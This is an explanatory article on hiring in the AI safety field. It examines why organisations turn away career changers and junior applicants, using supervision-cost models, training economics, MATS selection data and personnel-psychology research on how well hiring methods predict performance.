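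Some of the rejections may also have been justified. One organisation told the career changers' interviewers that candidates with impressive operations CVs had done surprisingly badly in its work trials. The best performer had a less obviously relevant background but was thorough, used good judgement and prioritised well. This supports judging candidates by work tests rather than CVs, and suggests that long experience doesn't guarantee competence in a new setting.

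Searches may also run long because some organisations aren't ready for a senior employee. A commenter on the field-builder's findings argued that a truly senior job involves the power to make decisions, which young founders can be uncomfortable giving up. They may then search indefinitely, or cite cultural fit when they reject someone who might disagree with them. The commenter offered no evidence of how often this happens.

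These accounts are mostly about operations, management, policy and product work, so they don't show that AI safety organisations turn away experienced machine-learning researchers. Some evidence suggests that the organisations don't. In 2024, few wanted to hire connectors, but most told yams and colleagues that they would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas.

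Engineers from other fields also seem to have an easier time than operations staff. Apollo Research hasn't required a formal background in AI safety in its recent hiring for product and security engineers. Experience from outside the field probably transfers best when the work is the same as elsewhere and an employer can test it directly.

### Commitment and knowledge of the field

Employers tell frustrated career changers that professional skill isn't enough. According to BlueDot Impact, candidates don't need years of AI safety experience, but they do need to explain in their own terms why the work matters, and ideally to have already made career choices that reflect this. BlueDot reasons that these small organisations can't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they need people with other motives for joining.

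Not every employer needs commitment from its staff to make up for low pay. METR offers between $285,548 and $428,581 for its cloud infrastructure engineer and describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. An employer that pays this much could still care about commitment, for example because staff have to decide which risks deserve attention.

Newcomers can also misunderstand what the field is about. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* describes conversations with people from trust and safety, the teams that handle abuse and harmful content on online platforms. They tended to assume AI safety was an extension of their own work. One worried that AI-generated images resembling satanic symbols might draw people into a cult. Another had read about a teenager's suicide and wanted to prevent similar harms.

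Many AI safety organisations work mainly on catastrophic risks, so someone with this picture of the field might do excellent work on the wrong problem. The post's author thinks it is hard to convince outsiders as strongly as employers may want unless those outsiders already think like effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, or longtermists, who put great weight on the distant future.

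Critics reply that experienced people can learn what they need quickly. In eight earlier interviews with AI safety organisations, several participants suggested that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most operations and management roles within weeks. Professional judgement and outside contacts take years or decades to build. If that is right, a junior who knows the field would need longer to make up for what they lack than an experienced outsider would.

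In the best example given, one organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. The new employee learned enough within weeks and, according to the organisation, made it much more efficient. This is only one case, and organisations may be less eager to talk about hires who never caught up.

A commenter who had run a small AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without a great deal of individual mentoring. The commenter thought people can learn a short summary of the field's different worldviews and wrongly believe that they understand them. An employer who considers only the first job will miss two problems with hiring someone who never gets beyond the summary. That person may be fine as an accountant but will be hard to promote into a job that involves strategy, and another organisation might later hire them for a role they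 aren't suited to.

How long it takes to learn enough depends heavily on the job. Participants in the eight interviews disagreed even about research managers, who need both professional judgement and some scientific understanding. One thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought a few weeks of learning would be enough. The critics' case is weaker still for technical research, where yams and colleagues estimate that iterators from other fields may need six months or more of study. The leaders who told 80,000 Hours that a course or fellowship could be enough were not talking about technical research.

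Employers disagree about how to judge an applicant's commitment, as distinct from knowledge. In the eight interviews, some put commitment first, because a new employee can learn about the field but may never come to care about it. Others thought that anyone who applied for a poorly paid job in an uncertain field had already shown enough commitment. The interviewers, who were themselves trying to move into AI safety, suspected that hiring managers sometimes mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment.

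Mistaking fluency in the field's language for commitment would favour juniors over older outsiders. A student who has spent two years in an AI safety group knows the vocabulary and the people, but may have given up very little to be there. At least three of the career changers had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, which is stronger evidence of commitment than fluency. The interviewers found that nobody had systematically tested whether committed newcomers or polished professionals do better in the job.

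## Why do organisations say they cannot take on juniors, and do the reasons hold?

The main explanation is that juniors need supervision and few people can provide it. MATS Research drew this conclusion from its interviews in late 2025. A junior needs somebody to help choose the question, check the experiments and notice when a project is failing. AI safety has few researchers with enough experience to do this, and each can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work drops. Extra money doesn't help much in the short run, because an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms its supervisors. Employers therefore look for people who can already work alone.

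This can be true even if the rejected juniors are promising. Someone might need eight hours of a supervisor's time each week for a year and then be excellent, but an employer without those hours to spare would still turn them down.

Coefficient Giving, a funder that expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026, has described the same limit in its own hiring. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) is an appeal for applicants by someone who hires for one of its AI teams. Asked why the funder didn't just hire bright young people, the author replied that generalist grantmaking often suits people straight out of university, and that four such hires had directed large sums and contributed to the team's strategy within 18 months. But the team could take on only so many of them before it needed more experienced managers. A commenter pointed out that all four had gone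 to Harvard or Oxford, so they may not be typical graduates. Grantmaking also isn't research, but this employer was happy with its juniors and still had to limit their number.

### When a junior pays off

A junior's first-year value depends on what the supervisor would otherwise have produced. Take the yearly output of a competent independent researcher as 1. A junior pays off at once only if:

junior's output > share of supervisor's time used × supervisor's output

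The numbers in the examples below are illustrative. Suppose a junior produces 0.5 units of work and takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time. A supervisor who would otherwise produce 2 units gives up 0.4, so the organisation gains 0.1. A supervisor who would otherwise produce 3 units gives up 0.6, so the organisation loses 0.1. The organisation breaks even at 2.5 units, so the best researchers can be the worst people to assign as supervisors. That may be too pessimistic, since a better researcher may also get more out of the junior. If the stronger supervisor raised the junior's output to 0.7, the organisation would again gain 0.1.

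Even when a junior adds to an organisation's output, an experienced hire usually adds more. Under the supervisor whose own output is 2, someone who produces 1 and needs 5% of the supervisor's time adds a net 0.9, nine times as much as the junior. If an organisation is shortest of supervision, it should compare candidates by how much they produce per year of a supervisor's time. On that measure the experienced hire is eight times as good, producing 20 units to the junior's 2.5.

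However, a small loss in the first year is a poor reason to refuse a junior, because the organisation may recover it in the second. Suppose the junior stays for a second year, produces 0.8 and needs a tenth of the supervisor's time. Even under the supervisor worth 3, the organisation gains 0.5 that year. Since it lost only 0.1 in the first year, hiring makes sense if the junior's chance of staying is better than one in five.

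With some juniors, the initial loss is far larger. The next example is a junior who arrives with very little research experience and has a supervisor whose work is valued at 3.

| Year | Junior's output | Share of supervisor's time | Supervisor's lost output | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.15 | +0.85 |

Hiring this slow starter leaves the organisation 0.2 behind after two years and 0.65 ahead after three. An employer should therefore make the hire if it expects the junior to stay for three years, but not if it expects them to leave after two. The decision depends heavily on how long juniors need a lot of supervision, which the interviews with employers don't show.

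The same figures show why an employer might leave a post empty for months instead of training someone. An experienced hire under this supervisor adds 0.85 a year. If finding one takes a year, the organisation still gains 1.7 over the three years, compared with 0.65 from the slow starter. The search would have to last more than two years for training to add more. This assumes the organisation has only one vacancy. With enough money and supervision, it could hire the junior and keep searching.

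### What refusing juniors does to the whole field

When an AI safety organisation hires an experienced person from another, the other organisation loses that person. The field as a whole can get more supervisors only by training them or attracting them from outside.

If each senior trains *k* juniors over *T* years, and a fraction *q* of those juniors become seniors, the number of seniors multiplies by 1 + *kq* every *T* years. If *k* is 3, *q* is 0.5 and *T* is 3, it grows by a factor of 2.5 every three years, or about 36% a year. These numbers are also illustrative, and ignore departures. If 10% of the existing seniors left each year but their juniors still finished training, growth would fall to about 31% a year.

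A field that started with 100 seniors and trained at this rate would have 250 after three years and 625 after six. If it refused all juniors for the first three years and then trained at the same rate, it would have only 250 after six. The pause would give its 100 seniors more time for research during those three years, but the field would end up with 375 fewer seniors and could supervise 1,125 fewer juniors. By turning juniors away to save their supervisors' time, employers would have made the shortage of supervisors worse.

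Some teams are growing much faster than 36% a year. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while MATS and the nonprofit FAR AI were doubling. An organisation that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years. To keep the same proportion of seniors through training alone, each senior would have to produce seven more in that time, which means training 14 juniors if half of them succeed.

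Fast-growing teams probably hire many of their experienced people from outside. The field gains supervisors if those people come from universities or technology companies, but if they come from smaller AI safety organisations, those organisations may be able to take on fewer juniors.

### How many juniors can one person supervise?

The available figures for the number of people per manager or mentor range from about one to 20. Kidd recalled managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 reports and one person on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. A MATS cohort has roughly 1.2 fellows per mentor. The MATS interviewer gave a figure of five to ten more iterators per new manager.

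These figures come from different arrangements. Many MATS mentors have full-time research jobs elsewhere, so a ratio of 1.2 doesn't show how many juniors they could direct if supervision were their main job. Managers' direct reports at frontier labs include experienced people, who may need little more than a regular conversation.

A manager with 18 reports and no other duties could give each of them just over two hours of a 40-hour week. The junior in the first example needs eight hours a week, so five such juniors would fill the manager's week and leave no time for research. A team with 18 people per manager can work only if most of them are fairly independent. The labs therefore demand independent people partly because of how they have organised themselves.

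Kidd described the extra management that new hires need as a real problem for fast-growing teams. Each hire has to be good enough to justify it, and preferably able to become a research lead or manager before long. He thought this was why many people who retrain to a moderate level still can't get hired. A lab could hire people who are less independent if it added a layer of managers, but it would have to find those managers first.

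None of these figures is a measured ratio of supervisors to juniors. A useful measurement would record hours of supervision rather than names on an organisation chart, count juniors separately from experienced staff, and show at what point adding another junior makes everyone's work worse.

### Other reasons for refusing juniors

**Hiring mistakes.** According to MATS Research, a bad hire is too great a risk for organisations with so little supervision to spare. Suppose a junior has a 70% chance of adding 0.5 in the first year and a 30% chance of subtracting 0.6. The average result is a gain of 0.17, but a loss would hurt a six-person nonprofit much more than a lab with hundreds of staff.

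This reason is weaker if the employer can end a bad hire's contract early. If it noticed the problem after three months and lost only 0.15, the average gain would rise to about 0.3. Fear of mistakes is therefore a better argument against permanent jobs than against short contracts.

**Large codebases.** Someone who knows a frontier lab's code has to review a newcomer's work, so juniors take up more of a supervisor's time in their early months. Experienced outsiders have the same problem because they haven't seen the code either. They probably learn it faster, having done something similar elsewhere, which is a reason to prefer them but doesn't show that juniors can't learn it.

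**Headcount limits.** When internal limits stop a large organisation from growing, juniors become less attractive because each would fill a post that could go to an experienced hire, and the team will usually want the person who produces more. The supervision argument doesn't explain the refusal in these cases.

**Short funding.** Kidd said hiring managers told him that they had the money and a clear need but couldn't find people who met their standard. He also pointed to the large amount of grant money available and about a dozen venture capital firms focused on AI safety. Some organisations may still be unable to pay for a junior. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that could put an extra $10 million to good use.

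The appeal gives several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. The organisation might want a wider range of funders, or its next project might fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for a grant. It might also be waiting for a grantmaker to have time to consider it, or have found soon after its last grant that it could spend more. An organisation can therefore be short of money even when its funder has plenty, partly because the funder is itself short of experienced staff. Lack of funds is a believable reason for a small nonprofit to refuse a junior, but not for a well-funded lab.

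**Short AI timelines.** Someone who expects AI to transform research within two years has little reason to start training that takes three. Many staff at frontier AI companies reportedly expect AI research and development to be fully automated in the next year or two. In January 2026, however, Kidd treated 2033 as a reasonable central estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at 20%.

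Whether an employer gains from hiring the slow starter can depend on these views. Suppose that AGI would make the junior's later work worthless, which is the assumption least favourable to training, and that the work has a 90% chance of still mattering in year two and an 80% chance in year three, roughly in line with Kidd's view. The expected gain over three years then falls from 0.65 to 0.43, or to about 0.1 if the junior also has a one in five chance of leaving each year. But if the chance that the work continues to matter is only 50% each year, the employer expects to lose 0.24 even if the junior never leaves.

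Timelines have to be very short to be a good reason to refuse a junior who would take a long time to become useful, and they are a weaker reason to refuse one who would be useful within months. Short timelines may also change the work itself. As its timelines have shortened, Coefficient Giving has moved towards finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more staff time and background knowledge than responding to applications.

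### Who pays for training

An employer who trains a junior may not be the one who benefits. The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in *Human Capital* (1964), distinguishing general training, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific training, which helps only at the employer that provides it. Learning to design a good experiment is mostly general, and learning one lab's internal software is mostly specific.

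In Becker's account, a worker with general training can get a wage elsewhere that reflects their higher output. The employer that trained them has to match that wage or lose them, so it can't recover the cost of the training and won't pay for it. Workers pay instead, by accepting lower wages while they learn. If they can't afford to, for instance because nobody will lend to them against their future earnings, too little training takes place.

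Suppose the slow starter leaves after one year for another AI safety organisation. The first employer has lost 0.7, while the second gains 0.5 in the second year and 0.85 in the third if it provides the same supervision. The field is still 0.65 ahead after three years, but the employer that did most of the training has made a loss. If every employer reasons this way, each will wait for another to train the people it wants to hire.

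Becker's solution works less well when the scarce resource is a supervisor's attention. A junior can accept a low salary, as MATS fellows effectively do, but even one who worked for free would still need eight hours of the supervisor's week. The money saved on salary helps only if the employer can use it to get more supervision.

Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke qualified Becker's conclusion in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999), showing that employers may pay for general training if it raises workers' output by more than it raises their wages. For example, if training makes a junior worth $100,000 more a year but raises their salary by only $60,000, the employer gains $40,000 for each year they stay. This can happen when changing jobs is difficult, or when other employers can't tell how good the worker has become.

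Both conditions hold to some extent in AI safety. MATS Research found that employers learn much more from working with someone than from credentials, interviews or publications, so an organisation that trains a junior knows things about them that its competitors don't. But the field is small, and a trusted researcher's recommendation can quickly spread that knowledge to other employers. Frontier labs can also outbid many nonprofits. A nonprofit may therefore gain less than a lab from training a strong junior, even if it supervises them equally well.

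AI safety organisations also differ from the profit-seeking firms in these models. A nonprofit that wants AI to go well might be pleased when a former junior does good work elsewhere, though it still has to find a replacement. Its funders have even more reason to care about the whole field. For example, donors fund fellowships, which provide general training that no single employer has enough reason to provide. But a three-month fellowship covers only part of the first year, which is the most expensive in the example.

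### Urgency and high standards

Critics think the refusal to train people fits poorly with the field's own sense of urgency. When technology firms badly needed staff during the pandemic hiring boom, they expanded quickly, took people who weren't yet a perfect fit and trained them. Critics argue that AI safety organisations would accept more hires who might not work out if they believed they had only five or ten years to prevent a catastrophe. They suspect that employers can be selective because they already have plenty of good applicants. They also ask why more money doesn't go into management and training if a lack of these is what holds organisations back.

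The comparison with technology firms has limits. Large firms already had layers of managers and established ways of training new engineers, while a ten-person nonprofit may have neither. Many firms that expanded during the pandemic also made large layoffs in 2022 and 2023, so their hiring boom is not obviously a model to follow. The comparison is fairer for frontier labs, which have plenty of money and in some cases are already growing very quickly.

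Coefficient Giving warned in its appeal that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit unused for another year, and it extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. A forum user called schizoid rentoid later posted what they said was the rejection email for the same jobs, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. They took the number as proof that the bottleneck was imaginary.

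The email is unverified, and even if it is genuine, 1,500 applications don't show how many applicants could do the work. It reportedly said that successful candidates had engaged seriously with AI safety or a related field, proposed strong projects and done well on a written assignment, but it didn't mention years of experience.

The critics have a better case against how organisations describe their needs. Julian Hazell, who made an earlier appeal for grantmakers, told a questioner that the field needed relatively senior people with perhaps six or more years of work experience. He later clarified that grantmakers didn't have to be senior, but that senior people were much more of a bottleneck, partly because management capacity was scarce. The questioner had stopped encouraging friends to apply for such jobs because organisations would ask desperately for people and then reject thousands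 of very smart applicants. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* estimated that candidates might collectively spend thousands of hours applying for a single post. Organisations waste much of that time when they advertise a general shortage but actually need a few managers.

Kidd has defended both the calls for urgency and the low acceptance rates, and he thinks the importance of the work justifies the calls. Critics had compared AI safety organisations with Harvard and Google, which also reject most applicants but don't plead for more people. Kidd replied that Google is huge, pays extremely well and doesn't need such unusual skills or such strong commitment to a mission. People Google rejects can also go to another large technology company, whereas AI safety has only about 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers across all roles and offers few alternatives. He believes the field has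 a moral reason to grow quickly that doesn't apply to Google or Harvard as a whole.

He has also argued that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, in which a mentor passes on knowledge that is hard to write down. Few people can act as mentors, and many trainees drop out. He expects that without programmes such as MATS, juniors would get grants, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would struggle to grow even with extra money.

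This defence doesn't show that current standards are right, and Kidd said he wasn't justifying AI safety organisations' hiring practices. He thought plenty of operations jobs, such as those in finance and human resources, didn't need deep commitment or specialist knowledge. MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for its own operations roles, which he said was because so many people apply. He regretted that so many people were giving up on the field, and hoped it could make room for more of them. Kidd heads a programme that places people in AI safety jobs, so he knows the employers well, but he also has an interest in people continuing to believe that the field needs them.

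Urgency can support either side. If there is little time left, an hour of a senior researcher's work is more valuable now, so more is lost when that hour goes to supervision. But the field also needs more capable people soon, and some juniors become useful within a year. An employer could reasonably refuse the slow starter in the earlier example and still be wrong to refuse the first junior, who makes up for the initial loss early in the second year. A policy of hiring only people who can already work independently excludes both.

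### Unable or unwilling?

Low acceptance rates can't show whether organisations are unable or unwilling to take on juniors. An employer with no one free to supervise juniors and one that prefers experienced staff would both reject nearly all junior applicants.

Unfilled places are more informative. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many have acceptance rates below 3%. These figures come from Zurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time. If a mentor was available for each empty place, the programmes had enough supervision but thought that none of the remaining applicants would make good use of it. But a programme may also count a place as available when it has a desk and a stipend, even if no mentor wants another fellow.

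The headcount limits in the MATS interviews also show that supervision isn't always the obstacle. But Coefficient Giving's experience supports the supervision argument, because the team had already hired graduates, liked the results and still expected to run out of managers. The argument is most convincing for small organisations, where a few founders do the research and manage everybody. Large labs have more control over how many managers they appoint and how many people each one manages.

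Watching what organisations do when they can supervise more people would give better evidence. If an organisation appoints a research manager and soon hires several juniors, lack of supervision was probably holding it back. If it uses the manager's time to support more experienced hires, it may simply prefer them. A funder could test this more directly by offering to pay for a junior's salary and the supervisor's hours. An employer that still refused would need another reason, such as the risk of a bad hire or a belief that the junior would take too long to become useful.

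Researchers could also follow juniors who narrowly got or narrowly missed a job, along with their supervisors. Three years of data on what the juniors produced, how much help they needed and whether they stayed would replace the invented numbers in the table. The supervisors' own output matters just as much, because the case for refusing juniors depends on how much research their supervisors would otherwise have done.

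## How well can employers tell which juniors are ready?

Some juniors become useful within months and others need help for years, so even an employer willing to train people has to guess which kind an applicant is. When a wrong guess has serious consequences, the employer will favour candidates it knows more about, even if the others are just as good on average.

In an invented example, where 1 is the yearly output of a competent independent researcher, an applicant with a track record is equally likely to add 0.4 or 0.6 a year, after allowing for the supervisor's time. A junior applicant is equally likely to add nothing or 1. Both add 0.5 on average. But if an employee who adds nothing also delays projects, and this sets the employer back by 0.4, the junior's average falls to 0.3 while the experienced applicant's stays at 0.5. To match the experienced applicant's average, the junior's chance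 of success would have to rise from 50% to about 64%.

The same doubt can favour the junior if the employer can replace a failed hire. Suppose it plans for three years, and after the first year replaces a failed junior with someone who adds 0.5 a year. A successful junior adds 3 over the period, while a failed one and the replacement together add 0.6. The average is 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the applicant with the track record. But if the successful juniors all left after a year and the employer had to replace them too, the average would fall to 1.3. An employer that can't keep its best juniors therefore has good reason to prefer the applicant with the track record.

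Better information would make it less of a gamble. Employers could in principle get it from tests, application forms, CVs or references.

### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

MATS can check how well it selects fellows because it asks mentors to rate them. The mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to the field's aims), and the overall rating is the average of the four scores.

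MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, from the same unsigned series as its applicant figures, compares scores on a timed coding test with both admission and ratings. For admission, it uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For ratings, it uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

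| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants who did well on the test were clearly more likely to get in, partly because MATS used the test in selection and recorded cheaters' scores as zero. Among those admitted, test scores had almost no relationship with mentors' opinions of them. MATS calls this a robust finding and treats it as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants for cohort 11.0.

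That recommendation may go too far, because of a problem called range restriction. Mentors only rate people whom MATS has admitted, and those people's test scores are more alike than the scores in the whole pool. When scores vary less, they correlate less with everything else. If *r* is the correlation in the whole pool and *u* is the spread of scores among the admitted as a fraction of the spread in the pool, the correlation among the admitted is:

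*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the test correlates with performance at 0.30 in the whole pool and a programme admits the top half of scorers, the spread of scores among those admitted falls to about 0.6 of its original size, and the correlation falls to about 0.19. MATS admitted only about 8% to 13% of these applicants, but it also considered other evidence, so the formula can't give the true correlation for its pool. The test might still be good at excluding people who can't program well enough.

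Selection can even turn a correlation negative. Scores on the coding test correlated with mission alignment at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. MATS describes the results for separate ratings as small and inconsistent, but this correlation was negative in every cohort. A likely reason is that applicants with mediocre coding scores get in only if something else about them is impressive, such as their commitment, while superb programmers can get in with less commitment. Among fellows, better programmers would then tend to be less committed, even if coding skill and commitment were unrelated among applicants.

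Range restriction also appears elsewhere in MATS's data. For cohort 10.0, MATS combined grades for research, technical and soft skills into one application score. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports how well that score predicts whether at least one mentor's team ranked an applicant. The AUC is 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, but 0.68 among the 791 who reached the final stage. MATS had used the score to decide who reached that stage, so it had already screened out people with low scores.

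Anthropic and OpenAI run a joint MATS team with its own five-hour research-engineering test, which 87 of the finalists completed. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the application score correlated with the test result at only 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but its interval also included zero. An employer could learn very little from the application score about which finalists would do well on this test. All 87 had already passed several stages of selection, so the result is weak evidence of how well the score would separate strong engineers from weak ones in the full pool.

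### What the rest of the application adds

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses a statistical model to predict mentors' ratings from applicants' coding test scores, education, technical background and, from cohort 8.0 onwards, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. The result is given as the share of variance in the ratings that the model explains. At 0%, the model would do no better than guessing the average rating for everybody, and at 100% it would predict every rating exactly.

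The model explained 8% of the variance among 57 fellows in cohort 7.0, 34% among 67 in 8.0 and 26% among 55 in 9.0. The accompanying text gives the figure as under 25% in every cohort, but the table shows higher figures for 8.0 and 9.0. MATS repeats the mistake in its overview, giving the share as "at most ~25%".

The true predictive power is probably lower than the table suggests, however. A model with many features and few people will fit some of the random noise. The usual correction is:

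corrected share = 1 − (1 − *R*²)(*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

Here *R*² is the original share, *n* the number of people and *k* the number of features. The description of the model suggests five features for cohort 7.0 and nine for the later two. If that is right, the corrected shares are about 0%, 23% and 12%. In the later two cohorts, applications partly predicted how well fellows would do, but most of the differences between fellows remained unexplained.

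No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. Reviewers' scores for research independence looked useful in 8.0 and 9.0, the two cohorts that had them. This is encouraging because employers want that quality so much.

An applicant's publication record also helped. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting which fellows would later publish. In MATS 8.0 and 9.0, reviewers' scores for earlier publications contributed most to the predictions. These AUCs are probably too high, because MATS built and tested each model on the same fellows, and one cohort had only 21. But people who have already published are presumably more likely to publish again. A publication record is little help in judging juniors who haven't yet had the chance to publish.

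A direct test of research taste might help such a junior more. In MATS's cohort 10.0, 393 finalists evaluated an imaginary research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors' teams ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. Test results barely correlated with application scores (0.03), so the test measures something the application misses. It is not yet clear whether this is research taste, because MATS had no ratings yet for the fellows it admitted. Cheating is also a problem, since the 24 people flagged for misusing AI tools scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top group's 64.4.

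### Are mentors' ratings a good measure?

Predictions may be weak partly because of the ratings themselves. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four scores mostly move together, even though they are supposed to measure different things. In each of four cohorts, the weighted combination of the scores that captured the most variation between fellows accounted for 60% to 69% of it. If the scores had been unrelated and equally variable, that figure would have been only about 25%.

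MATS attributes the similarity of a fellow's four scores to the halo effect, in which a mentor who is pleased with a fellow overall gives high marks for everything. But the most capable fellows may also be better at most things. Some mentors may be more generous than others, and since MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows, it is hard to separate a fellow's ability from their mentor's generosity. Whichever explanation is right, an employer would learn little from any one score beyond what the average shows.

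Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers' grades for these plans barely agree with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts, and almost none between the grades and later publications. Someone can write a poor plan and still do good research. But if two groups who have seen a fellow's work disagree this much, there is little reason to expect an application form to predict either group's assessment accurately.

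The ratings also don't measure how well a fellow works without a mentor, which is what employers most want to know. The fellows had mentors throughout, and none of the four scores records how much help a fellow needed.

### Do years of experience predict performance?

There is far more evidence about which hiring methods work outside AI safety. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers to see whether their experience before joining an organisation predicted how they did there. Experience had a correlation of 0.06 with job performance, across 44 samples and 11,785 people. The correlation was 0.11 for performance in training and zero for whether people stayed. Experience in similar tasks, jobs or occupations predicted job performance hardly any better, with a correlation of 0.07.

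In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared experience with other hiring methods and found that most of them predict performance less well than psychologists had believed. Earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction by applying correction factors from studies of applicants to studies of existing employees, whose scores usually need little correction. Their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, lists the revised average correlations and a lower value that the correlation should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

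| Method | Average correlation with job performance | Lower value |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | −0.07 |

A structured interview asks every candidate the same planned questions, and a work sample test has them do part of the job. Sackett and colleagues took their figure for experience from Van Iddekinge's meta-analysis, so it doesn't independently confirm that result. It replaced an older estimate of 0.18. The older estimate came mostly from studies of how long employees had been in their current job, but an employer reading a CV needs to know about experience gained elsewhere.

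The difference between 0.42 and 0.07 matters a great deal when there are many applicants. If an employer chose the top 5% of a large pool by structured interview, they would perform about 0.87 standard deviations above the pool's average. If it chose the 5% with the most experience, they would be only 0.14 above. (These figures assume that scores and performance are both roughly bell-shaped.)

Even a good interview leaves most of the doubt about any one person. A method that correlates with performance at *r* reduces the spread of likely outcomes to √(1 − *r*²) of its original size, which is 91% for a correlation of 0.42. An employer for whom one bad hire would be a disaster has reason to stay nervous after an excellent interview. Sackett and colleagues show that combining several methods helps. They tried combinations of one to five common methods, and the average correlation across all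 of them was 0.47.

Van Iddekinge and his co-authors suggested in LSE Business Review that experience predicts so little partly because the usual measures count time in a job, not how well the person did it. Jobs with the same title can also differ greatly between organisations, so what someone learned in one may not help in the next.

### Are research jobs different?

These studies cover many occupations, most of them unlike AI safety research, and experience may matter more in complex work. ScienceForWork's *Recruitment*, a summary of the meta-analysis for managers, reports that earlier experience somewhat predicts performance in highly complex jobs, such as those of physicists and neurosurgeons, and in jobs of low complexity. This is consistent with the table. If correlations vary between settings as much as Sackett and colleagues estimate, the correlation between experience and performance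 would exceed 0.21 in about one setting in ten. Even a correlation of 0.21 would make experience a much weaker guide than the average structured interview.

A more serious difference is that the studies mostly measure job performance, often as rated by a supervisor, while a small AI safety nonprofit also needs to predict how many hours of help someone will use. Two employees could get the same rating even if one needed a weekly conversation and the other needed a full day of help each week. Years of experience might predict how much help someone needs better than they predict ratings, but neither meta-analysis reports on this.

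Van Iddekinge and colleagues found one exception that supports the employers. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a new job, which is also when they need the most supervision. The exception rests on a small number of studies, but it suggests that experienced people get a head start that shrinks with time, so an employer that needs results within six months has a better case for asking for experience than one planning for three years.

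A single correlation can also hide a large benefit early in a career. Researchers might learn a great deal about finishing a project in their first two years, but little more between years 10 and 15. The overall correlation would then be small, but it would be wrong to conclude that a recent graduate and someone with three years' experience were equally ready.

The evidence shows that employers shouldn't assume years of experience are a good sign of independence, though it doesn't show that they are useless as one. In Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), Van Iddekinge said that experience may matter in some situations but that employers measure it badly. Asking what an applicant did when an experiment failed, and who decided what to try next, should reveal more about independence than asking how long they were employed.

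Two of the better methods, work samples and knowledge tests, suit people who already have the relevant skills. Sackett and colleagues warn that they are generally inappropriate for entry-level jobs in which people learn the skills after being hired. They can identify a junior who is ready now, but not one who would be excellent after a year of training. It isn't clear from the research whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced people as for experienced ones.

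Medicine also has trouble predicting which beginners will do well. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues studied new doctors at five emergency-medicine training programmes and found that the factors used to select them did not correlate with their later performance. These doctors had all passed a demanding selection process, so the limited variation among them may explain some of the result.

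### The word of a known colleague

The employers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. This makes sense, because a CV reveals little. A colleague who has spent months with someone knows how much help they needed and what they did when a project went wrong.

Employers also know how to interpret praise from a familiar colleague. MATS Research reports that generic academic recommendations carry little weight because, as one person complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

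The value of a referee's praise depends on how often the referee withholds it. Suppose 30% of applicants are ready to work with little supervision. One referee recommends 90% of those who are ready and 80% of those who aren't. This referee's recommendation raises the chance that an applicant is ready from 30% to only 33%. A stricter referee recommends 80% of the ready applicants and 10% of the others, so their recommendation raises the chance to 77%. An employer can only tell the two referees apart if it has seen how their earlier recommendations turned out.

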